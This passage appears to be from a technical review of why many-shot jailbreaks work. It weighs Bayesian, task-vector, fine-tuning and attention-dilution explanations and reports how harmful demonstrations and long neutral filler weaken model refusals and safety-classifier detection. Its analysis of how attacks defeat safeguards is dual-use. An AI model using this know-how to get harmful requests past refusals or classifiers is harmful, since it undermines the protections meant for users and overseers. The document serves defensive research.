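For example, let $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the tipping point is 16 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. Doubling the prior log-odds to −8 raises it to 64. A low prior therefore protects a model better here than in the plain Bayesian example, because later demonstrations add less to the log-odds.

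The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers tested 25 different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths, and averaged the results for each combination over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the equation's four parameters to the resulting 725 values for each set of questions and each model.

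On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability formed S-shaped curves when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and steering shifted the curves left or right. Predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the measurements at 0.98 on average, and predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97. The predictive model also fitted Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B well. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few demonstrations to adopt the personas.

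Because the effects of steering and context add in log-odds, a small amount of steering that seems harmless with an empty context could change a model's behaviour sharply once the context contains some demonstrations. For example, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 1.8% to 12% if the log-odds start at −4, but from 27% to 73% if they start at −1.

The correlation of 0.98 was easier to achieve than it sounds, because Bigelow and colleagues held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time rather than the longest prompts. The test therefore shows that the equation can interpolate between measured strengths, but not how well it would predict results for 500 demonstrations from results for 50. Many of the values also lie on long plateaus near 100%, which any S-shaped curve would match.

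Very strong steering vectors pushed the answers towards chance, even after many demonstrations, and steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. Vectors built from prompts that already contained demonstrations worked less well than vectors built from a single question, after the researchers scaled both kinds to the same length. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that steering and demonstrations move a single belief.

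### Harmful requests on newer models

Yes-or-no personality questions differ from harmful requests in an important way. The unwanted answer is a single word, and the model's usual alternative is the opposite word, not a refusal. *Posterior Reweighting* applies the same idea to real harmful requests, with up to 12 demonstrations. Converting its success rates for text attacks into log-odds gives a rough check on whether each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence:

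| Demonstrations | GPT-5.4 success | Log-odds | Qwen3-VL-8B success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | −2.11 | 21.5% | −1.30 |
| 4 | 29.2% | −0.89 | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 8 | 35.7% | −0.59 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 12 | 46.9% | −0.12 | 61.7% | 0.48 |

If each demonstration provided the same amount of evidence, each would add the same amount to the log-odds. On GPT-5.4, however, the first four demonstrations added 1.22, the next four 0.30 and the last four 0.46. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the total gain grew roughly with the square root of the number of demonstrations, which is consistent with Bigelow and colleagues' equation when $\alpha$ is near 0.5.

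The curve can also flatten for reasons other than slower learning. As with repeated attempts, averaging over easy and hard requests can flatten it even when evidence accumulates at a constant rate for each request. The success rate may also level off below 100%.

When a prompt contained two harmful and six harmless text demonstrations, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 12.2%, close to the 10.8% with no demonstrations. As a rough estimate, three harmless demonstrations therefore offset one harmful one.

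The study also looked for a safe mode and a harmful mode inside Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers collected the model's hidden states under different sets of demonstrations and fitted them with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. The researchers took this as support for the two modes, but the clusters could also reflect differences between the prompts.

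### Whether models really update like this

A fitted curve cannot identify the circuit that produced it, and an S-shape is especially weak evidence. When a model chooses between two words, its softmax output gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

where $z$ is the score that the network assigns to each word just before the softmax. Any process that steadily moves this difference will produce an S-shaped curve. The process could be Bayesian updating, a growing task vector or a fading refusal signal.

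Direct tests of Bayesian behaviour have given mixed results. The order of the demonstrations makes no difference in the plain Bayesian model, which adds up their contributions, but it mattered a great deal in Dai and Patel's tests on Gemma.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a learner gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads. If it generates the next toss from its own forecast and updates on the result, the new forecast may be higher or lower, but the average over both outcomes must still be 60%. The language models they tested satisfied this property over short runs, but their forecasts drifted over longer ones. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the failure is still relevant because many-shot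 jailbreaking depends on long runs of examples.

Some evidence suggests that models update quickly. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to text written in the voice of a character other than the Assistant. The first tokens were much less likely under an ordinary prompt than under a prompt that set up the character, but the gap narrowed over several dozen tokens. Because the text was the same in both cases, a general improvement in prediction from reading more text cannot explain the narrowing. The result is consistent with the model shifting probability from the Assistant to the character, although the researchers call this Bayesian interpretation speculative. The model could also be picking up the character's style rather than any willingness to misbehave.

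For the dispute over dilution, the hardest problem is that a weaker refusal signal can look like a change in belief. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are

$$E(N) - R(L)$$

where $E(N)$ is the evidence from $N$ demonstrations and $R(L)$ is a refusal signal that depends on the prompt's length, $L$. If a fixed block of padding lowers $R$ by 2, the whole curve shifts as though the prior had risen. In the earlier example, the tipping point would fall from 16 demonstrations to 4, exactly as it did with steering. If the prompt instead grows longer with every demonstration, the fall in $R$ gets mixed into the evidence term, and the fit gives the demonstrations credit for an effect of length.

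### What padding should do

Text that is equally likely under both behaviours has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the log-odds. The simplest Bayesian prediction is therefore that meaningless padding of any length leaves refusals unchanged. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found near-perfect refusal rates in long harmless contexts. But Kim and colleagues found that meaningless text strongly affected Llama 3.1 70B in tests with a malicious instruction, which does not fit the prediction.

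A defender of the account could reply that the padding was not neutral. Placeholder text is unusual input for an assistant, and a model might associate it with documents where ordinary safety rules don't apply. Even a tiny bias could add up. If each token favoured the harmful behaviour by 0.0001 in log-odds and the model did not discount later tokens, 100,000 tokens would add 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. But a constant bias moves the odds in only one direction, so it cannot explain why essays first strengthened the attack on that model and then weakened it.

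Harmless demonstrations raise a similar difficulty. A safe assistant and a harmful one would both answer a question about cooking, so the answer should be weak evidence for either. But Dai and Patel found that harmless exchanges reduced compliance in two models. This fits the account if the questions also count as evidence, since ordinary questions are more typical of conversations with an ordinary assistant.

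The account makes a testable prediction about padding only if the likelihood ratio is fixed before the result is known. Researchers could fix it by adapting Wolf and colleagues' method, comparing the probability that an aligned model gives to the padding with the probability from a copy fine-tuned to misbehave. If the two probabilities were nearly equal over the whole text and refusals still weakened, something other than evidence about the assistant's behaviour would have to be the cause.

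## Task vectors and the drift of internal activations

If demonstrations teach a model to comply, something inside the model must carry what it learned from the demonstrations to the reply. Researchers have found activations that do this for simple, harmless tasks. When they copy one from a prompt full of examples into a prompt with none, the model performs the task. No published experiment appears to do this with harmful demonstrations, so the evidence on many-shot jailbreaking is less direct.

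### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposes that a model's earlier layers compress the examples in a prompt into a single vector, which the later layers apply to the question. For example, if the prompt is "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", the residual stream at the last arrow should hold something like "name the colour of this thing" partway through the network. The remaining layers then combine this with "corn" to produce "yellow".

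The activation at the arrow can also draw on the word "corn", so it might already contain part of the answer. To avoid this, Hendel and colleagues ended the examples with a dummy question, "plum", and recorded the activation at the last arrow. They then ran the model on only "corn" and an arrow, replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the recorded one, and ran the remaining layers. The inserted vector was the only source of information about the task in the second run.

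They tested this on 18 tasks with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector instead of the examples, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%.

Another test left the examples in place but inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from examples like "go" to "going", the model followed the vector 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the rates were 77% and 78%. An inserted vector can therefore override demonstrations that the model can still read.

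### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. The method is easiest to follow with antonyms, on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on many prompts of correct pairs, such as hot and cold or big and small, each ending with a new word. Average the output of every attention head at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, call this average $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$.
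2. Shuffle the answers, so that hot goes with small and big with cold, and end the prompt with "fast". The model can no longer work out the task. Suppose it gives "slow" a probability of 5%.
3. Replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. If the probability of "slow" rises to 12%, that head has a causal effect of 7 percentage points.
4. Repeat this for every head, average over many tasks and prompts, and choose the ten heads with the largest effects. The sum of their averages for antonyms is the function vector.
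5. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contains only "fast" and an arrow, about a third of the way through the network.

In symbols, with $\tilde{p}$ for the shuffled prompt, $y$ for the right answer and $\mathcal{A}$ for the chosen heads, the causal effect and the function vector are

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P\left(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde{p}\right), \qquad v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

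Across six tasks, adding the vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When asked in a sentence what a word usually means, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

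The shuffled prompts are a good control for length because they contain the same words and the same number of examples as the correct prompts. If a head's average activation restores the right answer, the head must therefore be carrying information about the task. Jailbreak research seldom has such a closely matched control.

### Where the vectors form and what they contain

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models after 0 to 32 examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better when inserted elsewhere. The in-context learning explanation requires this pattern, because many-shot jailbreaks also become more effective with more demonstrations. The two exceptions were counting tasks, where the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32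 examples gave.

Almost all the vectors that worked came from the token just before the answer. Activations at the other formatting tokens usually had no effect when Li and colleagues inserted them, yet a simple classifier could identify the prompt's task from nearly any of those tokens. A researcher can therefore read a task from an activation that does little to make the model perform it. Similarly, a harmfulness or refusal signal that researchers can measure may have little effect on whether the model refuses.

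An inserted vector's effect often faded over longer answers. When the answer had several unrelated parts, the vector usually supported only the first. Harmful replies are long, so a single vector's effect might not last through one. But a model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses, so a vector that changed only those words could still be enough for a jailbreak.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke task vectors into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret. In Gemma 1 2B they found two kinds of feature. Task-detection features activate earlier in the prompt, where an example completes the task. Task-execution features activate just before the model has to perform the task, with about 90% of their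 activity on the arrows. An execution feature for antonyms also activates on "and" in the phrase "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features, so the link between them is causal.

A similar circuit for many-shot jailbreaking would have one feature that detects each compliant answer to a harmful question and another that promotes compliance at the start of the model's own reply. If the in-context learning explanation is right, switching off the detector should stop the attack even though the prompt is just as long.

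It is less clear how the demonstrations combine into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of them. The averaging head in Anil and colleagues' toy model is a simple case of such a combination.

### Lost attention and added content

Demonstrations affect an attention head in two ways, and Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, separate them exactly. Let $u$ be a head's output with demonstrations in the prompt, and let $u'$ be what the output would be if the head ignored them and shared all its attention among the other tokens. Then

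$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention that stays on the other tokens, and $b$ is the content the head retrieves from the demonstrations. Attention dilution is a fall in $w$. In-context learning requires $b$ to contain information about the task.

Suppose that $u'$ contributes 10 units along the refusal direction, and that a long prompt reduces $w$ to 0.3. If the prompt is harmless prose that adds nothing along that direction, the total is 3 units. If it consists of harmful demonstrations that take the same attention and add −2 units, the total is 1. A model that refuses above 2 units would refuse after the prose and comply after the demonstrations, although both prompts diluted its attention equally.

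The equation separates the two effects only within one attention head. In earlier layers, attention to the demonstrations may already have changed the activations of the request's own tokens, and $u'$ includes those changes.

Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over a few dozen prompts with eight examples each, then applied them to prompts without examples. On Qwen3-4B, applying both at the fixed formatting tokens gave 67% accuracy on translation and 100% on putting words into capitals. Accuracy on both tasks was zero with only the scaling or only the added content, even when the remaining part was refitted, so these tasks required both dilution and content.

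GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, gave a different result. The model solved 74.5% of the problems without examples, 79.8% with the scaling alone and 79.6% with both parts. It could already solve most of the problems, and changing the weight on existing tokens was enough for the small gain. A chat model can also already comply with requests, so translation may be a poor guide to jailbreaking. Nobody has measured the two parts for harmful demonstrations.

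### The experiment that is missing

If in-context learning explains these jailbreaks, inserting a vector taken from harmful demonstrations into a harmful request with no demonstrations should make the model comply, and removing that vector from a many-shot prompt should make the model refuse again. Neither experiment appears to have been published.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a usable standard for the insertion test. A task vector has formed if inserting it brings performance close to that of the full prompt and above that of the bare question. If 128 demonstrations lead a model to answer half of a set of harmful requests it otherwise refuses, inserting the vector alone should lead it to answer close to half.

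The dummy request should be a harmful one that the model refuses without the demonstrations. If it were harmless, the recorded activation could encode that harmlessness, and inserting it would then produce compliance even if the demonstrations had taught the model nothing.

Even then, a successful insertion would also be consistent with refusal dilution. If a long prompt only weakens the refusal signal, the activation at its last token has a low refusal component, and copying the activation copies that component too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a second vector, recorded for the same dummy request after plain prose of equal length. If only the vector from the demonstrations produces compliance, prompt length is not the cause of the compliance.

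Researchers could also restore the refusal component of the inserted vector to its usual level for a harmful request. If the model still complied, the vector must contain something besides a weak refusal signal. If the model refused, the result would be less conclusive, because a model might learn to comply by lowering that component.

For the removal test, researchers would keep the demonstrations in the prompt and subtract the vector at the last token. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. The model should still be able to learn a harmless task from examples, since an intervention that damages all in-context processing would stop the attack without revealing much about it.

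If inserting a task vector fails to reproduce a behavior, the model may still have learned that behavior from the examples. On Qwen3-8B, eight examples taught the model to reverse a sequence with 67% accuracy, but a task vector recovered only 9% and a function vector 21%. Xiong and colleagues' method, which acts at many positions and keeps the scaling, recovered 60%. The model had learned the task, but a single fixed vector did not capture it. A single vector may likewise fail to capture compliance with varied harmful requests.

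### Attempts to steer the attack

This kind of transplant has been done for adversarial suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that copying activations from successful attacks into failed ones restored the jailbreak in most cases.

The closest result for many-shot prompts comes from Bigelow and colleagues' steering experiments, but those used yes-or-no personality questions, so they provide little evidence about whether such a vector can overcome a refusal.

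Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by steering the model with vectors that represented who was speaking. They took one vector from earlier work on how a model recognises its own text, another from the difference between the user and assistant labels, and a third from the difference between text under those labels. They hoped the model would treat the forged replies as the user's text and stop imitating them. They tried many layers and strengths, but every version was either too weak to affect the attack or strong enough to also disrupt normal in-context processing.

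They then trained the model with the vectors in place, in case it had been treating them as noise. This gave no reliable improvement over fine-tuning alone. Separately, the model learned to pick out tokens marked with the assistant vector perfectly, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks.

The vectors encoded the speaker's role and did not come from the harmful behaviour in the demonstrations, so these failures don't count as a failed removal test. They do suggest that, in this model, it is hard to separate the attack from ordinary in-context processing using a simple vector. Fine-tuning did separate them, since the model's performance on the odd-or-even task did not change.

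### Learning who is speaking

Anil and colleagues measured how a model adapts to unfamiliar speaker labels. They averaged the residual stream at the user labels and at the assistant labels across 1,000 ordinary conversations, and used the difference between the two averages as a user-to-assistant direction. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as two kinds of fruit. They measured the cosine similarity between each new label's activation and this direction at layer 27 of 60.

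Over the first few exchanges, the label for the assistant moved towards the assistant end and the other towards the user end. When the team removed the first user message so that the assistant spoke first, the two labels started the wrong way round and then switched. The standard labels' similarity hardly changed during a conversation.

A general effect of length can't easily explain this, because both labels appear in the same conversation at nearly the same positions, yet their activations move in opposite directions. The model must be using the content of the exchanges to infer which label belongs to which speaker.

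This helps explain why attacks with altered labels still worked on Claude 2.0. But the conversations were ordinary, and nobody changed the labels' activations to see whether the attack depended on them. The model could learn from the context who is speaking and still need some other change before complying with a harmful request.

### The drift from harmful to harmless

Chen and colleagues placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before one harmful request and tracked the request's activation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first ran each model on separate harmful and harmless prompts and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the activations varied most. They then projected the activation at the last token of each many-shot prompt onto the plane defined by those two directions.

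The points lay among the harmful prompts with one demonstration and formed a separate cluster on the harmless side with 16. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay in order between these positions. Chen and colleagues describe the drift as nearly linear and conclude that each demonstration adds a small, consistent displacement.

A straight path on the map does not establish that conclusion. The number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so if each demonstration shifted the activations by the same amount, the move from 8 to 16 would be eight times as long as the move from 1 to 2. If the clusters were evenly spaced, each further demonstration would be adding less. The study reports the order of the clusters but not the distances between them.

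Length alone is unlikely to have caused the drift. Attack prompts in the study averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, so those with 16 demonstrations were probably no longer than a few thousand. Fu and colleagues saw little loss of safety in much longer harmless contexts. The drift is therefore better evidence for an effect of content than for one of length, although Chen and colleagues did not test the same request after harmless text of equal length, which would have been the obvious control.

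What the content does is harder to tell from the map. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in whether the model is about to refuse, so the plane probably contains most of the refusal direction. Write the displacement after $N$ demonstrations as

$$x_N - x_0 = -c_N\,\hat{r} + s_N\,g$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, $c_N$ is the amount by which the refusal signal has fallen, and $g$ is a new direction that promotes compliance. If the signal merely fades, $s_N$ is zero and the point still drifts from the harmful side to the harmless side. If the model learns compliance along a direction perpendicular to the plane, $c_N$ is zero and the map shows no movement at all. The plot is thus much better at showing a loss of refusal than at showing a new task vector. Measuring how much of the displacement lies outside the plane would help.

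Moving to the harmless side also did not guarantee compliance. According to the paper's text, attacks on Qwen succeeded only 22% of the time with 32 demonstrations (a table in the same paper gives 39.5%) and 39.5% with 256. On Llama, success peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. The map shows a single request, which may have been easier than most, but these success rates suggest that models do not stop refusing at the boundary between the clusters.

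Chen and colleagues gave all their harmful questions similar wording and all the answers the same layout, to reduce noise. The last-token activation may therefore have drifted partly because the model had learned which format to use next. Harmless demonstrations in the same format would show how much of the drift came from the format.

The map's axes may also change meaning during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent the same information as factual at the start and as non-factual at the end. These changes mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, and steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points. An axis fitted to isolated prompts may therefore not measure the same thing after 16 exchanges.

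Matching harmful and harmless prompts more closely would remove one source of error. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) used ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with the same structure and most of the same words. An axis fitted to such pairs is less affected by differences in wording, but it could still mix harmfulness with refusal, which do not always occur together. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that under some other jailbreaks, signs of harmfulness persist inside the model while refusal is suppressed.

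### Demonstrations as fine-tuning steps

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the attack to harmful fine-tuning. Suppose an attacker could train the model on $N$ harmful question-and-answer pairs. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures how badly the model predicts answer $i$, training would change the weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta_{\text{harm}} = \theta - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

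where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each pair pushes the weights in the direction that makes its harmful answer more likely. In a many-shot attack the weights stay fixed, but Chen and colleagues argue that the same pairs in the prompt have nearly the same effect on the activations.

Part of the argument builds on a 2025 result by Dherin and others, which is exact algebra in its simplest form. Let $A(x)$ be the vector that the attention layer passes to the MLP for the request alone, and $A(x) + \Delta A$ the vector it passes when the prompt also contains demonstrations. If $W$ is the first weight matrix of the MLP, then

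$$W\left(A(x) + \Delta A\right) = \left(W + \frac{W\,\Delta A\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}\right) A(x)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $W A(x) + W\,\Delta A$, because $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$ cancels the denominator. Adding context therefore has the same effect on this step as leaving it out and changing the weights slightly.

The identity holds for any context, including an essay or meaningless filler. It shows that one can describe a prompt's effect as a temporary change to the model's weights, but not that this change resembles training on the demonstrations. Showing the resemblance requires a further claim about the direction of the change.

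Chen and colleagues supply the claim in their next step. Let $m_N$ be the average of the gradients $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$ over the $N$ demonstrations. They treat the activation of request $x$ after the demonstrations, $Z^*$, as the activation of a model that has taken one small training step based on this average:

$$Z^*(x) = Z(x;\, \theta - \eta\, m_N)$$

They then expand it to first order, which gives the displacement

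$$\Delta Z \approx -\eta\, J(x)\, m_N$$

Here $\eta$ is an effective learning rate for the prompt, and the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the activation responds to small changes in the weights. The equation for $Z^*$ assumes that the prompt acts like a training step, and the expansion only derives what follows from that assumption. The paper nevertheless presents the expansion as a proof that the demonstrations move the activation in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

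The formula also averages the gradients instead of adding them, which matters because the paper aims to explain why more demonstrations work better. If all the demonstrations have the same gradient, the predicted displacement is the same for one as for 256. If the gradients vary at random, adding demonstrations reduces the noise but leaves the average displacement unchanged, as in the toy averaging head. The explicit fine-tuning formula adds the gradients, so the two formulas scale differently with the number of demonstrations.

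To get a steady drift, $\eta$ has to grow with $N$. One way is to assume that it grows in proportion. Another is to tie it to the share of attention that the demonstrations receive. With a fixed token that scores 4 points above each demonstration, as in the earlier example, the displacements compare as follows, taking the displacement after one demonstration as 1:

| Demonstrations | $\eta$ constant | $\eta$ proportional to $N$ | $\eta$ proportional to attention share |
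|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 12.6 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 30 |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 46 |

The last column grows almost linearly up to 16 demonstrations and then slows, which would be consistent with both the reported drift and the diminishing returns in other measurements. But the demonstrations' share of attention can rise only if the share of other tokens falls. On this reading, the content of the demonstrations determines the direction of the drift, while its size depends on attention dilution. The fine-tuning account would then rely on dilution, one of the mechanisms it is supposed to replace.

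A first-order expansion is also accurate only for small displacements, whereas the drift carries the activation from one cluster to another and can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the theory is an approximation and omits details of the architecture, the sampling of replies and each model's safety training. Elsewhere they call the attacked model "structurally isomorphic" to a fine-tuned one, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports.

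The averaged formula counts every demonstration equally, wherever it appears, but order mattered a great deal in Dai and Patel's tests on Gemma. The version that updates the weights token by token could account for order, though Chen and colleagues do not derive an effect of order from it.

Their defence, which adds one example of a refusal after the request, sharply reduced attack success. This is weak support for the theory behind it, because such an example could work for many reasons.

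A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations, record how the request's activation moves, and compare that movement with the one caused by the prompt. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison. Fine-tuning on harmful answers probably weakens the refusal signal too, so the two movements could agree along the refusal direction even if the model had learned nothing from the prompt. Agreement would support the account much more strongly if it remained after that direction was removed from both.

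## How attention spreads thin over a longer context

Attention weights sum to one, so adding demonstrations reduces the attention on the harmful request. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the model attends to the request and to the added text.

### When added text takes attention away

Take one attention head and a prompt of $n$ tokens, $k$ of which belong to the request. Suppose each request token scores $\Delta$ points above every other token. The softmax formula then gives the request a share of

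$$p = \frac{k e^{\Delta}}{k e^{\Delta} + (n-k)}$$

For a request of 50 tokens, the shares are:

| Prompt length in tokens | Share if all tokens score alike | Share if the request scores 6 higher | Advantage needed for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 91% | 3.7 |
| 32,000 | 0.16% | 39% | 6.5 |
| 128,000 | 0.04% | 14% | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 2% | 9.9 |

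As the prompt grows from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the request's share of attention falls by a factor of 128 if all tokens score alike, but only by a factor of about 2.6 if the request's tokens score 6 points higher than the rest. With that advantage, each request token gets as much attention as about 400 other tokens, so the request keeps most of the attention until the rest of the prompt exceeds about 20,000 tokens.

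Solving the formula for the advantage gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{n-k}{k}$$

The advantage must therefore grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length to hold a given share of attention. Each doubling of the length requires about 0.7 more points, and each tenfold increase about 2.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states this rule for one relevant token among many irrelevant ones, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves it for a group of relevant tokens.

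*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded attention scores, so in any head that attends to the whole prompt, each token's share of attention must approach zero as the prompt grows. But this might not happen until the prompt is far longer than any used in practice. If every token in a 50-token request scored 15 points higher than the other tokens, the request would still get half of a head's attention in a prompt of 160 million tokens.

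The kind of text added matters as much as the amount. If the filler scored 10 points below the request instead of 6, the request would keep 97% of the attention at 32,000 tokens. Text that resembles the request may score nearly as high, in which case a few hundred tokens would take most of the request's share.

### Dilution inside a working model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a 600-million-parameter model to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. On one question set, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000, or about a million tokens.

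They then looked at the layer where the model begins to commit to an answer. The relevant document's share of that layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total output shrank by only 36%. Almost all of what the layer added to the residual stream now came from irrelevant documents.

The logarithmic rule suggests correcting for dilution by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents. On a second question set, this raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.5% to 56.8%. Dilution was therefore a large part of the problem, but the relevant document's own scores also fell as the collection grew. Many of the added documents were close matches for one of the questions, so they drew more attention away from the relevant one than neutral filler would.

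### Harmful text in neutral filler

*LongGuard* tests for dilution in safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. It covers 15 classifiers (13 models, two of them run in both a strict and a lenient setting). The researchers placed a harmful passage in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. For comparison, they filled the same lengths with copies of a harmful passage. As the text gets longer, the share of harmful words falls only in the version with neutral filler.

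| Text around the harmful passage | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

If the effects of length and dilution are additive, length accounts for about a third of the loss in neutral filler and dilution for the rest. This split is approximate because repeating a passage may itself disturb a classifier. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five of nine small classifiers can fail on lengthened harmful text with no filler added. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) similarly found that an activation-based detector fell close to chance on long prompts with harmful content throughout.

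The longer texts mainly made the classifiers miss more harmful text, while their accuracy on safe text changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. The loss varied greatly between classifiers. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from detecting 84% of harmful passages to 69%, while WildGuard-7B went from 86% to almost none. The loss also occurred with filler other than Wikipedia text. Average detection by six of the classifiers fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversations, computer code or Chinese text.

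Classifiers also detected the harmful passage more often at the start or end of the text than in the middle, and for prompts this gap grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. Token count alone cannot explain this gap, so attention scores, or how the model uses what it attends to, must also vary with position.

Filler on the same topic as the harmful passage improved detection by an average of 1.7 to 4.5 points over random filler. Shah and colleagues found the opposite in chat models, whose refusals weakened more when the padding was on the topic of the request. The LongGuard paper suggests that related text keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. A chat model might treat the same text as a harmless reason for the request, but neither study tests these explanations.

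### From attention to verdict

The LongGuard researchers then measured attention inside six of the classifiers, from the last token of the input, where the verdict forms, and averaged it over all heads and layers. In neutral filler, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. If every token had received an equal attention score, the share of a fixed-size passage would have fallen by a factor of 128. The classifiers therefore kept attending much more to harmful words than to filler, as in the example with a 6-point advantage, but not enough to keep the share constant. When copies of the passage replaced the filler, the share of attention on harmful words rose.

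The decision margin is the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", so a positive margin produces an unsafe verdict. With neutral filler, the margin shrank in all six classifiers. In several it often fell below zero, and those classifiers then labeled harmful text safe. The margin showed no general decline with repeated passages.

The researchers also compared attention, margin and detection across 48 combinations of classifier and length. After they controlled for length, attention correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with detection at 0.83. They say this is consistent with a causal chain but doesn't prove one. The 48 combinations include only six classifiers, which weakens the evidence because fixed differences between the models could produce much of the correlation.

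In each classifier, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention it received. To find the most selective heads, the researchers divided each head's attention per harmful token by its attention per filler token. In the simple calculation above, this ratio is $e^{\Delta}$, so a head with a 6-point advantage has a ratio of about 400. The heads that ranked highest across all lengths were mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. The rankings were similar in the general-purpose models underlying the classifiers, so safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones.

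Two interventions tested whether attention to the harmful passage affects the verdict. Both used texts of 8,192 words or more, on which the six classifiers normally detected 47.8% of harmful passages:

- **Hiding the filler.** When the classifiers could see only the harmful passage and the fixed parts of the prompt, detection rose to 70.2%. When they could see an equal amount of filler instead, they still gave an unsafe verdict 24.0% of the time. Those verdicts were false alarms, since no harmful text was visible, and some of the normal 47.8% were probably no better founded.
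- **Boosting the selective heads.** The researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to sum to one. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Boosting the same number of random heads slightly lowered it.

The selective heads therefore help cause the verdict, but even the strongest boost recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did. The filler must also interfere in other ways, perhaps through other heads or by changing how earlier layers represent the harmful passage.

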